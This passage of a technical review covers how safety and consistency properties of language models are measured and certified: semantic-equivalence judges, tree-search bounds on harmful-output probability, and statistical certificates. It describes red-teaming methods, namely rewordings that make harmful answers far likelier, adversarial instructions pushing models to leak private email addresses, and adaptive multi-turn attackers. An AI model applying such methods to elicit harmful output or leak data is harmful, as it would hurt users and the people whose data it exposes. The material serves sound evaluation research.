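A model that satisfies agreement with ε = 0.01 therefore has a distance of at most 0.01. It must also give a single meaning at least 99% of the time for each input. That requirement suits a question with one right answer but not a request to suggest a name for a cat. If a model chose evenly among 100 names, two of its answers would match only 1% of the time, even if the request were worded the same way both times.

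Requiring only that the output distributions be close allows this variety but can miss rare failures. If a rewording raises the probability of a dangerous answer from one in a billion to one in a thousand and changes little else, the distance between the distributions is only about 0.001.

The oracle version checks each answer separately instead of comparing the two. If each fails with probability at most ε/2, both pass with probability at least 1 − ε. The oracle version therefore reduces to the high-probability specification of Dvijotham and colleagues, with the oracle's judgment replacing the linear inequality. This avoids defining equivalence between outputs, but it requires building an oracle that can identify acceptable translations.

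### Meaning classes from two-way entailment

Agreement and closeness both require sorting answers by meaning. The usual method comes from research on detecting unreliable answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, so that if either is true, both are. They judge entailment in the context of the question. "Paris" alone is not a statement, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it is equivalent to "The capital of France is Paris."

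They draw ten answers to a question and go through them in order. A language model or a smaller classifier checks whether each answer entails, and is entailed by, one member of each existing class. The answer joins a class if both hold, and starts a new class if it matches none. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of all texts in it, and they estimate it from the sampled answers. If seven of the ten answers say Paris in various wordings and three say Lyon, the simplest estimate is 0.7 for Paris and 0.3 for Lyon.

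Farquhar and colleagues then compute the entropy of these probabilities, which is high when the answers spread over many meanings, and use it to predict which answers are wrong. The AUC for telling wrong answers from correct ones averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. Grouping answers into classes therefore improves the prediction, though the test did not measure how often the classes are right.

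The rule can go wrong, as one of their own examples shows. When asked when a television service launched, the model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate classes and treated the model as uncertain. The difference probably did not matter to the person asking, although it might matter in a contract.

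Telling the judge to overlook such differences can put contradictory answers in the same class. *VISTA* (2026) asks a language model to judge entailment while ignoring the level of detail, then puts any answers connected by a chain of equivalent pairs in the same class. Such a judge could count "1998" as equivalent to both "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998", so the two dates would share a class.

True equivalence has no such chains, because if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this when they compare an answer with only one member of each class. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses the same shortcut. But if a judge's verdicts form chains, the classes depend on the order in which the answers are compared. Starting with "1998" puts all three answers together, while starting with "1 October 1998"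 separates the two dates.

The judges may also be poor at recognizing when two answers mean the same thing. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested common ways of comparing answers on sets of 1,000 pairs. Entailment classifiers gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a longer sentence. A general-purpose sentence encoder, which compares embeddings, gave an average of 0.91 to pairs whose answers differed only in the key fact and so contradicted each other.

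These averages are not error rates, since a score of 0.91 for contradictions would do no harm if equivalent answers always scored above 0.95. But Hoche and colleagues also trained an encoder to compare answers to a given question, and existing methods detected wrong answers better with it in 120 of 126 comparisons. The best version reached an average AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. For their training data, they assumed that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is false for a request like "Name a river in France".

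### How much wording matters

The strongest evidence that wording affects the probability of a harmful answer comes from Angell and colleagues, whose repeated sampling exposed rare harmful answers. They had the language model Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, none meant to trick the models, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each. For Phi-4, the estimate was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ when the request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 0.19, about 200,000 times higher, when it was worded "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?"

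The effect also appears in direct sampling. For each request in a subset of 100, Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to its most harmful rewording. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

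A typical rewording would have a smaller effect than the worst of 25. The results also show a failure of equivalence only if the rewordings mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues call them "generally semantically equivalent" and print examples, but they do not measure how often this is true. Most of the examples are close in meaning, but not all. One user asks how to confront a neighbour and beat him up without getting caught, and the rewording leaves out the beating. Another wants to "trick" a shop into a refund, and the rewording leaves out that word. A model might reasonably be more willing to answer the milder versions. The two requests about xenophobia, however, seem to mean the same thing.

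The evidence from mathematics is weaker. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah (2025) asked two language models to translate mathematical statements from English into the formal languages of two proof checkers, Lean and Isabelle. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated the original statements, 37.5% produced Lean code that compiled on the first attempt. This rose to 45.3% with paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini and 47.2% with Claude's own paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini was the translator, the share fell from 9.7% to 7.3% with its own paraphrases and 7.0% with Claude's.

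The rise may have occurred because the paraphrases came from translating the formal statements back into English, so they may follow the formal version more closely than the original English did. Moore and Shah conclude that the paraphrases preserved meaning because their embeddings had a similarity of 62% to 78% with the originals. This is weak evidence, since Hoche and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.91 for contradictory answers. The study's measures don't compare the meaning of the outputs either. One checks whether the code compiles, which it can do while stating the wrong theorem, and the other counts overlapping words.

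Two-way entailment would be a poor test of whether mathematical statements have the same meaning, even with a perfect proof checker. Any two theorems imply each other, because each is true whether or not one assumes the other. The test would therefore treat Pythagoras' theorem and the infinity of primes as the same statement.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and format but not the questions. On one multiple-choice set, they first scored Gemma-2 by the probabilities it gave to the answer options. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model read the written answers and judged whether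 they matched the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates. They probably meant 1.7.)

This is good evidence that rigid scoring can exaggerate changes in average accuracy. But a model's answers can change even when its accuracy doesn't. It could answer half the questions correctly with one template and the other half with another, scoring 50% both times.

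The paper's human check shows that individual answers did change. For each question set, annotators judged one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect for 73% of questions, while the verdict depended on the template for the other 27%. These figures and the paper's agreement statistic imply that two randomly chosen templates led to different verdicts on roughly 5% to 9% of questions. The answers may differ in meaning more often, since two wrong answers need not be the same.

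Scoring can't explain all of this. In competition mathematics, software can check whether two expressions are equal. Hua and colleagues found this kind of scoring about as stable as the model judge. When people judged GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 of these problems, their verdicts on 16 still changed with the template. The model always chose its most likely token, so deliberate random sampling did not cause the changes either.

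The two sets of results are compatible. Hua and colleagues measured averages, which barely change if a harmful answer becomes a thousand times more likely but remains rare. Angell and colleagues measured such rare answers. However, their harm judge receives the request along with the answer, so if they gave it the reworded request, part of the shift could come from the judge.

### A judge with a known error rate

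What would settle the dispute is an equivalence judge whose error rate is known for the kind of text in question. If a judge wrongly separates 2% of equivalent pairs, even a perfect model will appear to disagree with itself 2% of the time, and nobody could confirm an ε of 0.01 from the raw verdicts. (If the error rates are known, one can correct for them.)

Published error rates for related tasks are higher than that:

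- In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a language model scored lists of five answers by how they grouped in meaning. It matched the consensus of two experts exactly on 66% of 100 lists, and to within one point on 91%.
- *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared meaning classes from entailment and from embeddings with those chosen by a person. On several measures of agreement, where 1 is perfect, the methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89.
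- In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model judged answers to legal questions against official ones. It rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct and accepted 3% of those they considered incorrect.

The legal example shows why a single error rate is not enough. That judge tended to reject answers that were right but lacked detail, much like the judge that separated "1998" from "1 October 1998". When this kind of judge compares two answers, it will make a model look less consistent than it is, while a judge that overlooks contradictions will make it look more consistent. Both error rates also depend on what counts as a difference, so someone has to write down that rule for each use before people label any pairs. For a prescription, the rule might be that the drug, dose and frequency must match.

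An error rate measured on random pairs also does not apply to a search for the worst case. If 1% of the rewordings that a judge accepts change the meaning, a set of 25 accepted rewordings has a 22% chance of containing at least one that does. A search for the most harmful rewording may well pick one of these errors.

Human annotators could judge whether the rewordings in Angell and colleagues' results keep the same meaning. The largest shifts come from the most harmful rewording of each request, so there are at most 309 pairs to check per model. If the shifts remain after annotators remove the pairs that ask for different things, wording alone can change the risk by orders of magnitude. If most of the shifts disappear, the models were responding largely to changes in what the user asked for.

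## Whether bounds can be proved for language models

With a trusted oracle, a fixed prompt and a fixed way of sampling, whether the model meets the specification depends only on P, the total probability of all the answers the oracle accepts. A computer can easily calculate the probability of any one answer, but there are usually too many answers to add up. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ answers of ten tokens. No efficient method is known for computing such a total exactly, because the problem is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle). According to *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026), this is true even for simple rules about how a text of fixed length ends. Researchers therefore try to prove bounds on P.

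### The tree of possible answers

The possible answers form a tree. The root is the empty text, each branch adds one token, and an answer is complete when the model draws its end-of-text token. One forward pass (a run of the network on a partial text) gives the probability of every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability that the model's answer begins with that text. The probabilities of all the continuations of a partial text by one token add up to the probability of that text, so the probabilities at the tips of the explored tree always add up to 1.

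Suppose that after some exploration, finished answers with a total probability of 0.7 have passed the oracle, finished answers with a total of 0.2 have failed, and the remaining 0.1 belongs to texts that have not been explored to the end. P is 0.7 if all of the remaining texts fail and 0.8 if they all pass, so these bounds are sound without any knowledge of those texts. If further exploration shows that 0.06 of the remaining 0.1 passes, the bounds become 0.76 and 0.8. More exploration can only narrow the bounds, so one can stop at any time and they will still be sound.

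The argument requires an oracle that always gives the same verdict on the same answer, which rules out a language-model judge that samples its verdicts. It also requires the model to finish with probability 1, which a length limit ensures. The proof covers what the oracle accepts, so the bound doesn't account for any kind of harm the oracle fails to detect.

### Exploring the most probable text first

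Wadhwa and colleagues released a verifier called BEAVER in December 2025 and revised it in November 2026. It keeps the same three totals as the example, for accepted, rejected and unresolved texts. At each step it picks the most probable unresolved text. If the text is a finished answer, the oracle accepts or rejects it. If not, BEAVER runs one forward pass and replaces the text with all its one-token extensions. BEAVER stops when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it has used up its budget of forward passes.

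The tree would grow too fast if BEAVER stored every token, so it drops the least likely ones. It keeps the bounds sound by adding their probability to the upper bound, as if they all led to acceptable answers.

The paper illustrates the method with a toy model that answers a request to list files with a shell command. The oracle rejects any answer that contains a command to delete files or change permissions, or that mentions the password file. With a tolerance of 0.08, BEAVER needs eight forward passes. By then it has confirmed 0.58 of the probability as acceptable and 0.09 as unacceptable, so P lies between 0.58 and 0.91. Each unresolved text has a probability of at most 0.06, but together they total 0.33. The tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved text but does little to limit the gap between the bounds.

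Part of that gap is avoidable. Four of the unresolved texts, with a total probability of 0.11, are already finished answers, so the oracle could judge them without another forward pass. The published algorithm leaves them unjudged because each has a probability below the tolerance. Judging them would move the bounds to 0.66 and 0.88.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier of this type can reach a given tolerance in fewer forward passes than BEAVER. A text is never more probable than its beginning, so if a text's probability is above the tolerance, the probability of each of its beginnings is too. Any verifier of this type has to expand every unfinished text above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. There are fewer of them than the length limit divided by the tolerance, regardless of vocabulary size. For a limit of 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001, that is fewer than 32,000.

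The theorem assumes that a verifier starts with nothing explored, expands one text per forward pass and spends no time consulting the oracle. Each assumption matters in practice. When the oracle was a toxicity classifier, it took 73% of the running time. A transformer can compute the next-token probabilities after every token of a 32-token text in a single pass, so a verifier that guessed likely answers, perhaps with the help of a smaller model, could expand 32 texts at once. The theorem does not cover such a verifier.

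The theorem also does not guarantee the narrowest bounds for a given amount of work. Suppose an answer starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the model writes at length after A but always stops after B. With two forward passes, BEAVER expands the root and then A, and resolves none of the probability. A verifier that expanded B instead of A would have resolved 0.4 of it.

### What the tests certified

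Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on privacy, secure code and toxicity, using 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined a request with instructions that push the model to misbehave. The privacy oracle rejected answers containing any of 3,294 real email addresses, the secure-code oracle applied a set of rules for detecting insecure C and C++ code, and the toxicity oracle was the classifier just mentioned. Answers could be up to 16 tokens long for privacy and 32 for the other two tasks.

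BEAVER defines a prompt as risky if P is below 0.9 and safe otherwise. It certifies a prompt as risky when the upper bound on P falls below 0.9 and as safe when the lower bound reaches 0.9. If 0.9 lies between the bounds, the prompt stays undecided.

| Model | Secure code: risky | Safe | Undecided | Toxicity: risky | Safe | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
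| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Model size was not an obstacle. Each prompt took about two minutes, and with 32 prompts running in parallel, a task took less than 25 minutes on one GPU, or two GPUs for the 70-billion-parameter model. On the privacy task, where an answer is little more than an email address, 15 to 26 forward passes per prompt were enough, and at most 52 of the 300 prompts remained undecided for any model.

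The baseline verifier samples whole answers and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. Its bounds are also sound, but it has to generate every token of every answer, and repeated answers don't tighten the bounds. Across the five models, BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many prompts as the baseline on toxicity and 1.2 times as many on secure code. On privacy the two were about equal, though the baseline needed 13 times as many forward passes.

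The figure of 7.6 depends on how the baseline uses its samples. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER's bounds prove that at least 68% of answers are toxic on average, and sampling can detect a rate that high without exact probabilities. If half the answers to a prompt are toxic, a sample of 20 will contain about ten toxic answers, whereas a model at the 10% limit would produce ten or more with a probability of only 0.000007. Twenty answers take at most 640 forward passes, and BEAVER used 595 per prompt for this model. An ordinary statistical certificate would therefore have identified most of these prompts with a similar number of forward passes, though it would hold only at a stated confidence level, which BEAVER's bounds don't need.

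Even so, two runs with identical settings put 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts in different categories, because the hardware computed slightly different probabilities. The bounds are sound only for the probabilities computed in a given run, a limitation one would expect from Szász and colleagues' work on deployed networks.

### Why so many prompts stay undecided

On secure code, BEAVER left between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model. Code can continue in many ways, each with a small probability, and lowering the tolerance reduces the number of undecided prompts only slowly. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on secure code when the budget was large enough for every prompt to reach the tolerance.

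| Tolerance | Undecided prompts | Average gap between bounds | Forward passes per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 176 | 0.393 | 219 |
| 0.001 | 143 | 0.247 | 1,161 |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 0.153 | 6,126 |

Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance shrinks the gap by a little under 40% and requires about five times as many forward passes. If that trend continued, an average gap of 0.01 would take roughly 80 million forward passes per prompt, and BEAVER would also have to drop fewer unlikely tokens. A 95% confidence interval of the same width needs about 38,000 sampled answers, or 1.2 million forward passes. For probabilities that are neither tiny nor close to 1, sampling gives a precise estimate with less computation, if a small chance of error is acceptable.

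The threshold of 0.9 is also far too low to address the arguments about attackers and volume. A prompt that BEAVER certifies as safe may still produce a forbidden answer one time in ten. To prove a failure probability below one in a million, BEAVER would have to show that acceptable answers account for more than 99.9999% of the total probability.

A further experiment with two reasoning models suggests that good behaviour can be especially hard to certify. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning is too long for the tree, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and bounded only the answer that follows each one. On toxicity, 301 of the 500 pieces of reasoning from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking contained a decision to refuse, but BEAVER certified the answer as safe after only one of them. A model can word a refusal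 in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance, so most of the probability stays unresolved.

The same experiment compared code drafted in the reasoning with the final answer. When this model's draft passed the oracle, the answer was certified risky 49% of the time. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line, so the mismatch in those cases is not evidence that the model planned one thing and did another.

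The main results are for plain sampling at temperature 1. When Wadhwa and colleagues verified Qwen3-4B with a temperature of 0.7, top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20, the number of undecided secure-code prompts fell from 144 to 9, and the number certified as safe rose from 53 to 189. The number certified as risky hardly changed (103 and 102). A company that controls its sampler can therefore prove much more about its model as deployed, with about a quarter of the computation.

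All of this requires the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders can't run BEAVER on a model they reach only through an API, though its developer can. A guarantee about the entire output distribution, instead of one property, would be much harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes a test that uses samples to check whether a model's distribution is close to a reference distribution. The number of samples it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of possible strings, so the test is infeasible for even ten tokens from a normal vocabulary.

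### Searching for harmful answers

Tree search has a clearer advantage over sampling when the event is rare. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (July 2026) used the same tree to prove lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer. They assume that once the oracle classifies a text as harmful, it stays harmful however it continues. The search can therefore count the whole probability of a harmful partial text without exploring its continuations.

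Nazeri and colleagues guide their search towards harmful text, because following the most probable texts first would be a poor way to find rare harm in a model trained to refuse. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model and record the tested model's internal activations on each. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction associated with harmful text. The search favours partial texts that are both probable and close to this direction. Half the budget goes to this search, and the other half to extending the most promising texts with their most likely next tokens.

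The direction may be misleading, especially in larger models, but that cannot make the bound wrong. The search adds up exact probabilities of separate harmful texts, and their sum can't exceed the total for all harmful texts. A bad direction only makes the search find less. (As printed, the second half of the algorithm does not remove a harmful text after counting it, so it could count the same answers twice. The description in words implies that it should stop there, so this is probably a slip in the pseudocode.)

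In one test with Llama 3.2 3B, the search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 0.0000004, using 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling produced about 69 answers with the same number of tokens. None was harmful, so the 95% confidence interval for the probability ran from 0 to 0.052. The oracle was crude, since it counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms.

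The true probability could still be anywhere between 0.0000004 and 0.052, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. For Phi-4 on another prompt, the best bound was 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. At that rate, a billion identical requests a day for a century would produce about one such answer. A bound that small adds little, because plain sampling gives every text some positive probability anyway.

Wadhwa and colleagues object that a one-sided bound can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. If the search finds almost nothing, the model may be harmless, or the search may have missed the harmful outputs. They also built their own version of the method and ran it with the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task.

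| Task and model | Certified risky by BEAVER | Certified risky by the guided search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure code, Qwen3-4B | 19 | 12 |
| Secure code, Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 13 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 8 | 6 |
| Toxicity, Gemma-3-12B | 47 | 20 |

The objection is correct, but Nazeri and colleagues designed the guided search for failures thousands of times rarer than the ones in this comparison. A prompt counts as risky here if more than 10% of answers fail, and such common failures are among the most probable texts, which BEAVER searches first. The two methods could also be combined, since both add up exact probabilities in the same tree. Harmful texts that the guided search finds would lower BEAVER's upper bound on P.

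A proved lower bound on the probability of a bad output is sometimes enough, as in the earlier example of a court that wants to know whether a model can reproduce a copyrighted passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) proves such bounds for passages that the model reproduces with a few changes. A 50-token passage has more than 10¹² versions with at most two tokens replaced, too many to check individually, so its method keeps the 20 most probable partial texts at each step and, at the end, adds up the probabilities of those that are close enough to the original.

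For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% probability of reproducing the exact text. The combined probability of three close versions, including the exact one, was 35.8%. The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples, while reliably estimating a probability near 0.001 by sampling takes about 100,000. The search works because memorised text is probable at every step, so it rarely drops out of the top 20. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that the search recovered some memorised passages that 100,000 samples would be unlikely to produce.

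### Keeping only the likely tokens

LLMchecker, a tool that Gross and colleagues published in September 2025, uses probabilistic model checking, a long-established method for computing the probability that a random process reaches a given state. The tool turns the tree of likely continuations into such a process and passes it to an existing model checker. It discards the less likely tokens at each step, so its results don't cover them.

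Gross and colleagues call their results exact, but this is true only for the truncated process. For the original model, each result is a lower bound. In one comparison, they had Gemma-2B generate two tokens and measured the probability that the text leaned towards male terms. Keeping enough tokens at each step to cover 90% of the probability gave 0.005. Keeping only nine tokens per step gave 0.004, with a tree about one-twentieth the size. Even the larger tree can leave out up to 19% of the probability over two steps, so the true value could be between 0.005 and 0.195.

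That undermines comparisons between models. On the same prompt with five tokens, the tool gave 0.0003 for Llama-2-7b and, as mentioned earlier, 0.0365 for Mistral-7B. Since the discarded part can exceed two-thirds for either model, these results don't prove that Mistral has the stronger bias, or even that either model uses male terms more often than female ones.

A year later, the group closed this gap in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) by adding the discarded probability to the upper bound, as BEAVER does. They also expand the largest discarded pieces in further rounds. Their fixed cut-offs keep tokens with a probability of at least 0.5% and texts of up to 20 tokens with a probability of at least 0.01%.

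The tests used two small models. One has a vocabulary of 53 tokens and plans the steps for manufacturing a part. The other has 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, and it writes chemical formulas as text, with standard chemistry software as the oracle. The search found at least one valid molecule for 90 of 200 prompts. On those 90, the proved lower bound on the probability of a valid molecule averaged 0.084. The bounds are wide because the finished texts the search found, valid or not, held only 0.248 of the probability.

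For the other 110 prompts, Spieker and colleagues write that the model never produces a valid molecule, but their search shows this only for the texts it kept. They rightly warn of the same limit when discussing rule violations, where finding none among the kept texts does not prove that there are none.

### One prompt at a time

Sound bounds on a language model's output are therefore possible, even for a model with 70 billion parameters. But the proofs cover short answers, need access to the model's probabilities, and apply to one prompt and one decoding setting. Per-prompt verification drops the requirement in Dvijotham and colleagues' specification that the bound hold "for every x in X".

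The 2018 method could cover infinitely many inputs because its bound G(z) held for all of them at once. Nobody has an equivalent for these trees. Changing a word in the prompt changes the probabilities on every branch, so a verifier has to start again.

Checking every prompt is feasible when the list is short. Huang and colleagues' synonym rules gave at most 5,136 variants of a film review. BEAVER takes about 4.7 seconds per secure-code prompt when many run in parallel, and at that speed it would check 5,136 prompts in under seven hours. The manufacturing model accepts only 7,840 different part descriptions. Spieker and colleagues checked 2,744 of them on a version trained on half the data. For each one, they proved that the model writes a complete plan with its steps in the right order with probability at least 0.9. Checking the remaining descriptions could prove the specification for every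 input the model can receive.

This approach can't cover general prompts, since there are about 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) also proves a theoretical limit. For some classes of transformers that read a text and accept or reject it, no algorithm can always decide whether a given transformer accepts at least one input. Restricting the input's length makes the question decidable, but still very hard.

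A bound that holds for every prompt is possible if the system can be changed. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for keeping a chatbot on topic even under attack. The method trains a small guide model only on text about that topic. The system returns an answer proposed by the main model only if the main model's probability for it is not too far above the guide's. After a fixed number of rejected proposals, the system declines to answer.

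Suppose the system allows the main model's probability for an answer to be at most 4 times the guide's per token, and the guide gives each token of some ten-token off-topic answer a probability of 0.01. The system can return this answer only if the main model's probability for it is at most 4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. With one proposal per request, no prompt can obtain the answer with a higher probability than this. If a jailbreak raises the main model's probability above the limit, the system rejects the answer. The guide does not receive the prompt, so an attacker cannot use the prompt to change the guide's probabilities.

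The bound covers only one exact answer, but the same information can be worded in countless ways. Emde and colleagues say that adding up the bounds for all forbidden answers is intractable. For answers of N tokens, the total is at most 4ᴺ times the probability that the guide writes something forbidden. At 100 tokens, 4ᴺ is about 10⁶⁰, so this limit is vacuous unless that probability is below about 10⁻⁶⁰. Emde and colleagues therefore report the largest bound among a sample of forbidden answers, which does not limit the overall chance of getting a forbidden answer.

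Wadhwa and colleagues verify prompts drawn at random from a distribution and infer what share of that distribution is risky. They leave the model unchanged and do not claim a guarantee that holds for every prompt.

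## Whose distribution of prompts a certificate describes

BEAVER's proofs cover one prompt at a time, but nobody can list in advance every prompt that users will send to a deployed model. One way to make a claim about many prompts is to define a probability distribution over them and test the model on a random sample. The resulting statistical certificate requires no access to the model's weights, but it applies only to the distribution that the tester chose.

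The tester draws prompts independently from the distribution, collects one answer to each, and has a person or program judge whether each answer is a failure. From the number of failures, the tester calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure rate. If there are k failures, the 95% interval contains every rate at which the probability of k or more failures and the probability of k or fewer failures are both at least 2.5%. At least 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate, whatever it is. For example, 12 failures in 200 answers give an interval from about 3% to 10%.

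Confirming a low failure rate takes many samples. If the true rate is p, the probability that n answers contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.000001, this probability drops to 5% when n is about three million. A tester therefore needs about that many answers without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most one in a million. If one answer fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total. Published certificates use far smaller samples. With 1,000 answers and no failures, the 95% interval extends to 0.37%.

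The rate is also an average over prompts, so it does not give the per-input limit that Dvijotham and colleagues asked for. A model with a failure rate of one in a million may still fail every time on a prompt that an attacker finds.

### A language for writing distributions

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for defining such distributions. A Lumos program starts from a graph in which each node holds a piece of text, such as a question or the name of a drug, and lines connect related nodes. The program picks nodes at random, with probabilities set by the programmer, and inserts their text into a template to form a prompt. It then sends the prompt to the model and passes the judge's verdict to the interval calculation.

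Chaudhary and colleagues rewrote three earlier certificates in this form and report results consistent with the originals:

- *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) sends pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail such as a person's gender. Both start with the same randomly assembled instructions meant to bring out bias, and a classifier checks whether the two answers treat the people alike.
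- *Decoding Intelligence* (2025) tests comprehension. One version uses a medical graph to generate questions such as which drug treats one disease but is dangerous for patients with another.
- *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (2025) follows random paths through a graph of harmful questions, where lines connect questions with similar meanings. A conversation passes only if every answer in it is safe.

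One version of the conversation test chooses each question based on the model's previous answer, moving further from the harmful goal after the model refuses and closer after it complies. A distribution can therefore represent an attacker who reacts to the model's answers, but the certificate then covers only that attacker's strategy.

The interval is valid only if the samples are independent and all come from the same distribution. Lumos therefore requires that outside tools, including the judge, keep no memory between samples and do not change during the test. The model must meet the same conditions, but a tester cannot ensure this if a provider hosts the model and may update it at any time.

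Chaudhary and colleagues argue that sampling gives the strongest guarantees possible for real deployments. They say that verifiers that analyse a network's weights are too imprecise and do not scale to current language models, and that outsiders can't run them on closed models. They also think some failures are inevitable among so many possible prompts, so the failure rate is what should be measured. This is a good argument for outsiders testing a closed model, who have only its answers. It is too strong as a general claim, because the model's developer has the weights, and Chaudhary and colleagues use BEAVER for one of their own main results.

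### A driving model in the rain

The best-known result from Chaudhary and colleagues concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested two models on pictures from a driving simulator, with 200 scenes per certificate. In one set of scenes the road was always clear for a right turn, and the question was "Is a right turn possible?" Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024, answered correctly 83% of the time in clear weather but only 6% of the time in heavy rain, with an interval from 3% to 10%. They conclude that the model gives incorrect and unsafe answers with a probability of at least 90%.

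The answers were incorrect but probably not unsafe, because the model advised against a turn that it could have made. In one case it cited poor visibility, as a cautious driver might. The correct answer was also "yes" in every scene, so a model that ignored the picture and always said "yes" would have scored 100%.

A less prominent result is more worrying. Another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, correctly judged whether the car needed to stop in only 19% to 30% of clear-weather scenes. If half of these scenes contained a barrier, as in the rainy version of the test, the model missed at least 40% of the barriers, even assuming all its correct answers came from scenes that had one. In one scene with a plainly visible barrier, it answered that the road was clear.

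### Private email addresses

Chaudhary and colleagues' other main result is that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. They used ten requests to complete someone's address from the Enron emails, a public collection of a company's internal mail. For each request, their program generated 50 random sets of instructions that push the model to comply. BEAVER bounded the probability of a leak for each of the 50 prompts. They then used a statistical formula, the empirical Bernstein inequality, to turn the average of these bounds into a certificate for the whole distribution of prompts.

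The 24% is the average of the certified lower limits on the probability of a leak for ten requests. The limit was 79% for three requests and zero for the other seven. The true probability for those three is probably higher, because with only 50 samples the formula subtracts 0.209 for sampling error even if all 50 values are the same. The reported limit of 0.791 is exactly what remains if BEAVER found a leak almost certain for every prompt. The average was 24% with or without the adversarial instructions.

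This figure is hard to reconcile with another in the paper, where Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one answer per prompt and certified that between 94% and 99% of answers were free of leaks. They explain that these answers came from the model's default decoding settings, while BEAVER covers all possible answers. But default settings favour likely text, so they should not suppress a leak that is almost certain under plain sampling. The two calculations may have used different definitions of a leak, or one of them may contain an error. In BEAVER's own privacy tests, sampling and exact bounds led to almost the same classification of prompts.

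### Exact bounds on a random sample of prompts

Wadhwa and colleagues also combine BEAVER with sampling, but they estimate the share of prompts that are risky instead of averaging the bounds. A prompt is risky if the probability of a forbidden answer is more than 10%. If every prompt had a 5% chance of a forbidden answer, the average would be 5%, but no prompt would count as risky.

Wadhwa and colleagues start the adversarial instructions in their prompts with a persona, such as an assistant that restores damaged database records. After each of the persona's sentences, a generator inserts each of 20 to 32 extra instructions with 5% probability. One of these tells the model not to redact the email address. The 300 prompts for each task are a random sample from this distribution, so they could calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of prompts certified as risky.

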